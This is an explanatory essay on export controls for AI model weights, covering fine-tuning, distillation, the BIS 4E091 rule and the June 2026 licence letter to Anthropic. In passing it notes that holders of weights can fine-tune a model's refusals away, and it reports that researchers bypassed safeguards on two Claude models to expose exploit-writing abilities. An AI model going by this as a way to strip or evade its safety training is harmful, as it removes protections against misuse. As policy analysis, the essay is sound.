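# Why export controls on AI model weights lose force when capabilities are cheap to rebuild

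## What model weights are, and the argument that controlling them stops working

Export controls on AI model weights require a company to get government permission before it sends the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, abroad. The United States wrote its first such rule in January 2025, in control-list entry ECCN 4E091, and announced that May that it would withdraw it. Nobody enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the withdrawal formal in November 2026. The government still has the legal authority to write another, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), so the main objection to such rules still matters. The objection is that a rival who never receives the controlled file can get the same ability some other way, soon and cheaply. This combines claims about files,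 law and how quickly AI companies catch up with one another, and it is easier to judge if each claim is examined separately.

### A costly file that is cheap to copy

A large language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The model converts text to numbers, transforms them through successive layers of arithmetic, and outputs a prediction of the next piece of text. Each weight sets how strongly one small unit of the calculation influences another, and together the weights determine what the model does with an input. The architecture, which is the plan of the layers and connections, is a separate and much smaller piece of information. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough chips to run them has a working model.

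During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with real examples, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer starts with pre-training, which runs the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge of language, code and facts but does not reliably do what a user wants. The developer then adapts it, partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, such as good answers to questions, or radiological images if the model is to read scans.

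People in the field measure the effort of training a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into it. California's law on frontier models, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about three thousand years to perform that many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

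The money buys a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying the file takes some hours and almost no money, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

A study of weight security by RAND (2024), an American research institute, compares reproducing a model's weights with already having them. An outsider who wants to reproduce them has to obtain the chips, data and training methods independently; the reported training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 was $78 million. Someone who already has the weights needs the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750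 words). Nine months after joining Anthropic, its security chief, Jason Clinton, said he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even with the file, running a model as large as Kimi K3 at any scale requires racks of specialised chips.

The leading American developers have mostly kept their weights to themselves. They run their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, as Vagle explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). Users of these hosted models send questions and get answers without receiving the weights file. A model is called closed if its developer keeps the weights and open-weight if anyone may download them.

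A company that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, cut off accounts, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses all these controls over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. The developer also cannot take back a release. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes in its study of open weights that such systems are designed so that no single party controls them.

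### What an export licence is for

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover shipments out of the country, re-export from one foreign country to another, transfer within a foreign country, and the "deemed export", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Licensing relies on the government being able to find and punish whoever holds the item, so that the holder asks for permission first.

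Export controls can reasonably rely on that for centrifuges, because each one has to be built in a factory and moved by vehicle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that published weights are more like encryption. The US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad in the 1990s by treating it legally as a weapon. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the attempt a failure because academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge anyway, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

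Whether a control works also depends on what it is meant to achieve. It may aim to deny a rival the capability, to delay the rival, or only to make the rival spend more money and chips on the same result. A control that fails completely at denial can still be useful if it achieves one of the other two aims.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee that from 1949 drew up lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom written with today's controls on China in mind, finds that it clearly failed if the goal was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a peer military competitor. It looks better as a means of delay. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But by a separate Pentagon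 calculation, Soviet spies and buyers cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. It is hard to say how much of any lead came from the controls, because Soviet industry was bad at absorbing even the foreign technology it obtained.

Something similar holds for present-day controls on chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open-weight models. The controls did not prevent China from developing such models, though they quite possibly made doing so more expensive.

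It is very difficult to permanently deny others access to something as easy to copy as weights, so the serious dispute is about how long controls can delay access and whether anyone uses that time. For example, delaying access to a model that can find software vulnerabilities by six months is worth a good deal if maintainers spend those months fixing them, but much less if nobody does.

### Getting the ability without the controlled file

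A rival who cannot get a licence has other ways to the same capability. They differ in what they require.

Fine-tuning requires weights. The rival may have downloaded or stolen them, or may use a company that holds the weights, runs the training for customers and gives them only access to the result. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the price of this cheap route at as little as $200 with QLoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers to work alongside them.

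Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. The teacher's weights never leave its own developer's servers. In a joint letter quoted in CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies defended the technique, which they described as "the practice of using one model's outputs to help train or improve another". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already has the ability, but that it can speed up the spread of what leading models can already do.

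In independent reproduction, a developer reaches the same capability by training its own model with its own chips, data and staff, without using the original model's weights or outputs. This is the expensive route, but its cost falls over time as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

Reconstitution here means obtaining a controlled capability by fine-tuning, distillation or independent reproduction instead of by receiving the controlled weights. In practice, developers mix these methods. A company may pre-train its own base model and then distil the reasoning of another developer's model into it, and an outsider will struggle to tell how much of the resulting capability came from each.

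### What "rebuilding a capability" can mean

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "rebuild", which people use for at least three different things.

Rebuilding a capability sometimes means restoring one that a developer suppressed. A base model may learn a good deal about writing malicious code, for example, and the developer then trains it to refuse requests for such code. The knowledge is still in the weights, so someone who has them can train the refusals away and, as NTIA observes, pass the altered model on to others.

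It can also mean specialising a model one already holds, so that it works better in a neglected language or on military documents. Fine-tuning does add something here, but little compared with the base model's general ability. The job is cheap because the model already has that ability.

Rebuilding a capability can also mean matching a stronger model whose weights one does not have. Suppose that open-weight model A can explain a software flaw and closed model B can turn the flaw into a working attack. Removing A's refusals gives a user everything A can do, and training A on a company's own code makes it more useful to that company, but neither change makes A able to do what B does. The obvious sources of the missing ability are B's answers or much more compute and data.

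If fine-tuning is cheap, restoring and specialising are also cheap for anyone who starts with strong weights. Whether matching is cheap remains an open question, and the $200 figure, though often cited in arguments about it, is not evidence either way. The LessWrong post likens controls on model creation to guarding a factory whose blueprints are already online. That comparison is fair for published weights, but it doesn't apply to a stronger model that nobody has published.

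### The argument in numbered premises

Stated carefully, the case against controlling weights runs as follows.

1. A licence binds only weights that are secret and within the government's reach.
2. Whoever holds strong weights can adapt them cheaply.
3. A rival can copy a model's abilities through its answers, without the weights.
4. Other developers reach the same level within months.

Therefore a control on weights buys a short delay, and the delay is shrinking.

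A commentary in Just Security makes roughly this argument. It accepts that export controls may gain time and still impose real costs in areas such as chipmaking equipment, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases and fine-tuning communities spread innovation around the world. Khawam, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), agrees that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but concludes more narrowly that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is an input or channel that a rival needs and cannot cheaply replace, and that a government or company can restrict.

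Cheap adaptation supports the argument less than its prominence suggests, and taken alone it counts against it. Another Just Security article explains that an adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for harmful purposes or study it to build a competitor. The less this costs, the more a thief gains from stealing the weights, and the stronger the reason to guard them. The conclusion depends on rivals being able to copy a model through its answers and to catch up quickly, because those would defeat a control even if the weights never leaked.

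Each premise could be false. The first would fail if governments could control published or foreign weights. It is hard to see how they could control a file already on thousands of private drives, but they could restrict future releases. The US government could require a licence before publication, and the Chinese government could hold back the next generation of Chinese models, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider a real possibility.

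Adaptation will remain easy unless strong weights resist alteration so well that restoring a suppressed ability takes nearly as many resources as training the model again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes such tamper resistance a key goal for open-weight models. One method is to leave dangerous text out of pre-training, so that there is much less for fine-tuning to restore. In practice, adaptation would also be difficult for a holder who lacked the chips.

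Copying a model by training another on its answers would fail if the answers contained too little information. The new model might then learn the original's style but not its competence. Copying would also fail if hosts became so good at detecting bulk collection that nobody could gather enough answers to make a useful copy.

The premise about catching up depends on the lag, meaning the time between a capability's first appearance in one group of models and its appearance in another. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The premise would fail if that lag grew long, as it might if the compute needed at the frontier rose faster than algorithmic progress lowered it, or if leading developers stopped sharing their methods. A lag can also be short without shrinking, and a constant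 six-month lag would still give the leader six months with every new capability. If followers keep up partly by distilling the leaders' models, the lag is short because copying is easy, and a host could lengthen it by stopping the copying.

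## How the United States has used export law on AI models

The United States has put AI models under export control twice. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting exports of model weights, but left American companies free to keep selling access to their models abroad. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of them, even though the weights would have stayed on Anthropic's servers. BIS dropped the 2025 rule before any company had to comply with it, and the 2026 order lasted eighteen days. The officials who wrote the 2025 rule accepted much of the argument that rivals can get the same capabilities elsewhere, and they wrote the rule to reflect it.

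### The entry for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, deals mostly with chips. It also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the government's list of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The entry covers the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

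BIS required a licence for every destination in the world, but how easily a recipient could get the weights depended mainly on where it had its headquarters. BIS named eighteen places besides the United States: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and twelve European countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany. A company based in one of them could receive the weights under a licence exception, without applying, and could keep them in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China. For companies based anywhere else, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. A British company could therefore have kept the weights in a data centre in Brazil, but BIS would probably have refused a Brazilian company a licence even for a data centre in London.

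The exception required the recipient to keep the weights in a facility that met certain security guidelines BIS had written for approved data centres. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet them. It imposed the condition because thieves can copy stolen weights and send them "anywhere in the world instantaneously", after which their spread is hard to stop. For companies in allied countries, the rule mainly set security requirements and did less to restrict access.

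Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American office can legally count as an export, called a "deemed export", and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of any nationality if their company was based in the United States or one of the eighteen other places, so a Chinese engineer at a Californian developer could have kept working with the weights.

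BIS was stricter with cloud companies, which rent out computing power. It added a "red flag" to its guidance for exporters. A red flag is a published warning sign, and a company that ignores one will have trouble claiming later that it suspected nothing. This one applied when a cloud company helped to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer based outside the listed places. BIS had in mind, for example, the American subsidiary of a foreign company, which could train a model in an American data centre and then send the weights to its parent. When the red flag applied, BIS would assume a substantial risk of unlicensed export, and the cloud company might have aided a violation. Cloud companies could still take such customers, but they were supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to.

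BIS put no new restrictions on hosted models, so customers anywhere could still use the most advanced American models through apps and APIs, the interfaces that let one company's software send questions to another's model. BIS considered this a strength of the rule because foreign users could benefit from a model while its weights stayed in secure places. It also meant that the rule did nothing to stop a rival from distilling a hosted model.

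### How BIS counted operations

BIS explained in the technical notes to the entry how to count operations toward the threshold. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, running one token through the model takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is therefore 6N for each token and 6ND for the whole training run. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

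Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. Collecting and cleaning the training data do not, with one exception that matters for distillation. If more than ten percent of the training operations use unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer must add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must also add all the operations used to train it.

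Suppose a company trains a student model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of that training uses answers from a closed teacher model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The student's own training is well below the threshold, but adding the teacher's operations brings the total to more than 2.3 × 10^26, so 4E091 covers it. BIS had therefore foreseen that a developer might copy a model with far less computation than the original required, and it treated the copy as if it had taken as much.

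This would have been difficult to enforce because BIS would have needed to know where a foreign company's training data came from, and the company would have had good reason not to disclose it. The company could also have avoided the control by publishing the student model's weights, because the entry did not cover published models.

### Two exemptions that depend on open models

BIS exempted published weights, as it generally does published information. It judged that, for the time being, the benefits to researchers, small companies and people working on safety outweighed the risks, and it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

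People who download a model often train it further, so BIS also had to decide when the result counted as a new model. It exempted the result unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 percent of a moving reference number, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The entry's own figure is probably the intended one, since it is exactly a quarter of 10^26.)

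Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than this limit. Training all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens would take at most 1.7 × 10^21 operations by the 6ND formula, about 15,000 times less than the limit. A company could therefore download a strong open model, fine-tune it on secret data and send the unpublished weights anywhere without a licence under 4E091.

The moving reference number comes from the second exemption, which BIS meant for closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that a hostile government can download the best open model, so it has no reason to steal a weaker closed one. BIS thus accepted a simple version of the reconstitution argument for every model behind the frontier. It expected foreign sources to keep producing powerful models, "rendering controls on general purpose models behind the frontier ineffective".

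BIS judged whether a closed model was "weaker" by the number of operations used to train it, not by its test scores. Officials would first find the best published model according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations someone would need to train an equally good model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that estimate was exempt. An exporter could make the judgement itself, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to classify the model.

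In effect, 4E091 covered a closed model only if its training had taken at least 10^26 operations and at least X. In January 2025, X was presumably below 10^26, so it made no difference. The table shows what would happen to four invented closed models if a developer published a much better model and X rose to 3 × 10^26.

| Closed model | Operations to train it | Compared with the new open model | Licence needed before | Licence needed after |
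|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 × 10^26 | Weaker | Yes | No |
| Q | 2 × 10^26, with secret and better methods | Stronger | Yes | No |
| R | 4 × 10^26, with wasteful methods | Weaker | Yes | Yes |
| S | 8 × 10^25, with the best secret methods | Strongest of all | No | No |

P is the case BIS had in mind. P has not changed, but its weights are no longer worth stealing, and its developer may now send them to any country without a licence under 4E091. The control covers fewer models because someone else published a better one, and it would cover fewer still whenever X rose.

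The rule controls the wrong model. Q needs no licence because it took relatively few operations to train, even though it is better than anything a rival can download and its weights are still worth stealing. R is worse than a free download but still needs a licence. BIS recognised in the rule that secret methods let closed developers get more ability from the same computing power. That makes the number of training operations a poor test of whether a closed model is weaker than an open one.

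The allowance for further training grows too. A quarter of 3 × 10^26 is 7.5 × 10^25, so a company could add that much training to a published model, enough to build a substantial new model on top of it, and still export the result freely.

BIS added that X "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This gave exporters some certainty, since a model that had become exempt would stay exempt even if someone later found a way to match the open model with less compute. But it is unclear how the sentence applies when an open model is better because its training method is more efficient. If a developer published an excellent model trained with only 6 × 10^25 operations, X for that model, read literally, would be about 6 × 10^25. P would not be exempt, even though anyone could download a better model. If officials instead calculated X as the number of operations older methods would need,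 it might be several times 10^26, and P would be exempt. This second reading fits BIS's purpose better.

### The threshold against real training runs

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute for two reasons. Models below that level were already stored worldwide and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have been pointless. Technical experts across the government also agreed that models at that level would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, but noted that the general agreement on this assumed a fixed architecture. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

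Methods then improved a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and adds that the figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. BIS counted that stage too, so the comparison is roughly fair. It may not be exact, because if Anthropic trained a model largely on text from an earlier Claude model, BIS would have added the earlier model's operations, and Anthropic may not have.

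If 4E091 had remained in force, it would probably have missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. It might still have covered the strongest. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, took more than 10^26 operations to train.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 operations on its own would miss some capable models. That threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the regulations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for laws on large developers. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what models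 can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

Lowering the threshold makes more sense for a domestic safety law than for an export control. A law like California's can require developers within the state's reach to publish plans and report incidents no matter how many similar models exist elsewhere. An export licence is useful only if foreigners cannot get something equally good without it. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered many models that BIS had considered pointless to control. The exemption for weaker models would then have released every model that took fewer than X operations, so once X was above 10^25, the lower threshold would have made no difference to those models.

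BIS seems to have wanted a delay in any case. It wrote that staged diffusion would give time to understand each generation's risks more fully and develop safety measures before the most advanced weights spread around the world. It set the chip allowances for approved foreign data-centre companies so that those companies would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind the frontier. It also argued that rivals without the weights would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own, so the control on weights relied on the control on chips.

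### Why BIS dropped the rule

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. That month, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The formal withdrawal came eighteen months later, with the November 2026 rule on remote computing.

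In its announcement, BIS objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Both complaints fit the limits on chips, which took up most of the text, much better than the entry on weights, 4E091. BIS's rejection of the rule is therefore weak evidence about whether controls on weights can work. Its reasons for rejecting 4E091 did not include rivals finding a way around it, and there are no licence decisions or enforcement cases under the entry.

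### The letter of June 12, 2026

Seventeen months after the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department avoided the measurement problem by naming two models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular transactions and takes effect without the publication or public comment that usually go with a new rule. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the News Times, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

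The law firm Mayer Brown gives the background and the legal grounds in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). According to public reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Behind those safeguards, the models could find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Lutnick relied on two provisions:

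- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's powers, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

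News reports differ on how much Lutnick explained. Bloomberg wrote that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters (2026), which also saw a copy of the letter, reported that he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both reports can be right if he named the risk without explaining why these two models posed it. The government had not published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out, so early discussion depended on Anthropic's description of it.

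Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on June 13 that no customer, American or foreign, still had access. Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreign persons at short notice.

The deemed-export part of the letter was the main difficulty. A host can make a fair guess at a user's country from their internet address, and can block whole countries. But neither an internet address nor a credit card shows whether a user is a foreign person, which for export purposes broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. The term covers a visiting foreign student in Ohio but not an American on holiday in Rome. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or immigration status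 of every user, including every employee of every corporate customer.

The Diffusion Rule had exempted the regular employees of American companies, but the June letter also covered any foreign person Anthropic employed in the United States. On its face, the letter required some of the people who had built the models to get a licence to use them.

Lutnick gave partial relief in a second letter on June 26, two weeks after the first. According to Mayer Brown, he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter gave no relief for Fable 5. On the same day, another developer announced that it was delaying wider access to its new models at the government's request,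 though no licence requirement applied. It said it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

The department lifted the controls four days later. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the withdrawal letter to June 30, eighteen days after the first letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick as citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The department therefore presented the withdrawal as a new judgement about risk and did not concede that it had lacked the power to act.

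The episode is better evidence about hosting than about export law. The government sent one letter to one company, and within about a day nobody could use the models. No government could cut off access to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 this way. But the order most affected people it wasn't aimed at, including American customers and people in allied countries. It is unclear whether it denied anything to Chinese or Russian intelligence, since anyone who had already used the models kept the answers.

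### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose an employee in Toronto asks Fable 5 to look for errors in a program. The request goes to a data centre in the United States, where the model runs, and text is sent back while the weights stay in the data centre. This is an export of the model only if access to the model counts as a transfer of it.

Mayer Brown explains why that would be new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software over the internet is not an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. The Diffusion Rule is also consistent with the earlier opinions,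 since BIS said in it that it was placing no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs.

Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed. The firm also considers the letter's worldwide reach unprecedented, because the military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries and the letter applied to every foreign person. It accepts, however, that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

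Distillation gives the department its best argument for controlling a model's answers as well as its weights. Export law treats technology as released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology. If a rival can question a model millions of times and use the answers to train a student model that performs similarly, those answers have revealed a good part of what makes the weights valuable. A control that covers only the weights then leaves open one of the main ways to get the model's abilities. BIS went some way towards this view in 2025, when it began counting the operations used to train a teacher model as part of its student's training total.

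The usual reply compares weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer can run but a person cannot usefully read. Under the EAR, giving a foreign person in the United States technology or source code is a deemed export, but giving that person object code is not. A foreign engineer in California may therefore use a controlled program, study its behaviour and write an imitation without anyone having released the source code. Weights are similar because a computer can run them but a person learns little by reading them. Someone who only sends questions to a hosted model does not even receive the weights.

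The comparison with object code is weaker for people who handle the weights. BIS classed weights as technology (the E in 4E091 denotes technology), and it exempted employees from the deemed-export rules, which would have been unnecessary if weights could never be the subject of a deemed export. But users of a hosted model don't handle the weights, so for them the reply seems right under the law as BIS had explained it until 2026.

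Even if one accepts the distillation argument, it supports much less than Lutnick demanded. Copying a model this way requires collecting its answers in bulk. That might justify requiring a licence for customers who collect answers on a very large scale, but it doesn't justify stopping someone in Toronto from using the model to check a program for errors.

A narrower approach would control answers based on their content. The control list already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly software that defeats a computer's defences, but exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. If an American engineer needs a licence to email such technology to a foreign customer, a company should presumably need one to send the same text when a model wrote it. Mayer Brown considers a similar reading possible, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive cyber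 output and was not claiming power over AI models in general. A host would then have to screen answers, which is difficult, but it would not have to know every user's nationality.

### The lawsuit, Congress and what came after

No court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, asking the court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. That ground was a natural choice because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Lutnick then withdrew the controls, including the order the plaintiff wanted cancelled. American courts usually dismiss a case once nothing is left to decide, though they can let it continue if the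 government could easily repeat what it did.

Members of Congress raised the action with the Commerce Department on June 18. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) said the action appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" and that it raised important questions for the rest of the American AI industry. The department does not seem to have replied publicly, and a reply became less urgent when the action was withdrawn twelve days later.

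The legal position has therefore changed little since June 12. BIS has no entry for model weights on its list, and the November 2026 rule deals with rented computing power. The June letter conflicts with the advisory opinions on remote access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on models in 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet classified, once it knows which technical features make a model dangerous. That would give developers more warning than a letter, but BIS would again need a measure of capability that does not quickly become obsolete as methods improve.

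## What a licence cannot reach: published weights and foreign models

A new BIS control on model weights could not restrict weights that someone has already published or that a foreign company trains and gives away. The first premise of the case against controls is that a licence binds only weights that are secret and within the government's reach. This is nearly true of existing files but less true of future releases, because a government can intervene before a developer publishes, as China has begun to do.

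### A file nobody can recall

Developers usually publish weights by posting them on a site such as Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads a model can post it elsewhere, for example on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. The US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take a model down, but that wouldn't remove the other copies. Fixing a dangerous flaw in the next version doesn't remove it from copies of the last one either.

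In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people kept sharing the weights. Any licensing system that lets approved recipients hold a copy risks a similar leak from each of them.

A ban on a published model would still change what law-abiding people do. A bank in New York would stop using the model, and American cloud companies would stop offering it. A foreign military laboratory with the file on its own computers would keep using it, so the ban would mostly restrict people it wasn't meant to stop.

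### How export law treats publication

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, software and technology count as "published" once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting a file on an open website is enough. With few exceptions, published material is outside the regulations, and the developer needs no licence to publish it. While the regulations included 4E091, an American company would have needed a licence to email its most advanced weights to a laboratory in Beijing, but not to post them on a public website where that laboratory could download them.

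BIS chose this rule and has made exceptions to it. It still requires people who publish some unusual kinds of encryption code to notify it. Since 2020, it has also controlled files that are ready to load into a 3D printer to make a gun's frame or receiver, even after someone posts them online. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. That is true under the current rules, but BIS could probably add a similar exception for weights, though it could be challenged in court.

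The gun files also suggest that such an exception would achieve little after publication. In 2013, people downloaded the plans for a plastic pistol about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department got the designer to remove them. An exception lets prosecutors charge the publisher and may deter the next one, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### When the same thing is available abroad

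Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain items made abroad with American technology, and in 2025 it applied the same idea to weights trained abroad on controlled chips. But to enforce the rule, BIS would have to find and punish someone. Moonshot AI in Beijing and Mistral in Paris publish models without asking BIS.

Export lawyers call this problem foreign availability. Congress acknowledged in the Export Control Reform Act that unilateral controls work less well on items widely available from other countries. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail this last test,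 and believes this is why agencies have imposed so few.

BIS judges foreign availability by comparing the quality of the foreign product and the quantity on offer. Quantity matters for machine tools, since a foreign factory that makes ten a year cannot equip an arms industry, but anyone can copy a downloadable model, so only its quality matters. Suppose the best foreign open model can complete 80 percent of a set of difficult tasks. Refusing to let an American company publish a model that completes 70 percent denies foreigners almost nothing. If the American model completes 90 percent, a refusal denies them the difference until someone abroad catches up.

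The answer also depends on who might misuse the model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that China may already have access to powerful closed models, whereas smaller groups rely more on open ones. A strong model on a Chinese company's private servers is therefore a reason not to worry about China getting an equivalent American model. But a terrorist group can't use the Chinese company's model, so there is still reason to worry about it getting the American one.

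The day after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to the order. Nobody trains a large model overnight, so the order can only have affected the timing and marketing. Still, a company in Toronto that had just lost Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 as a substitute. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the model as close to leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

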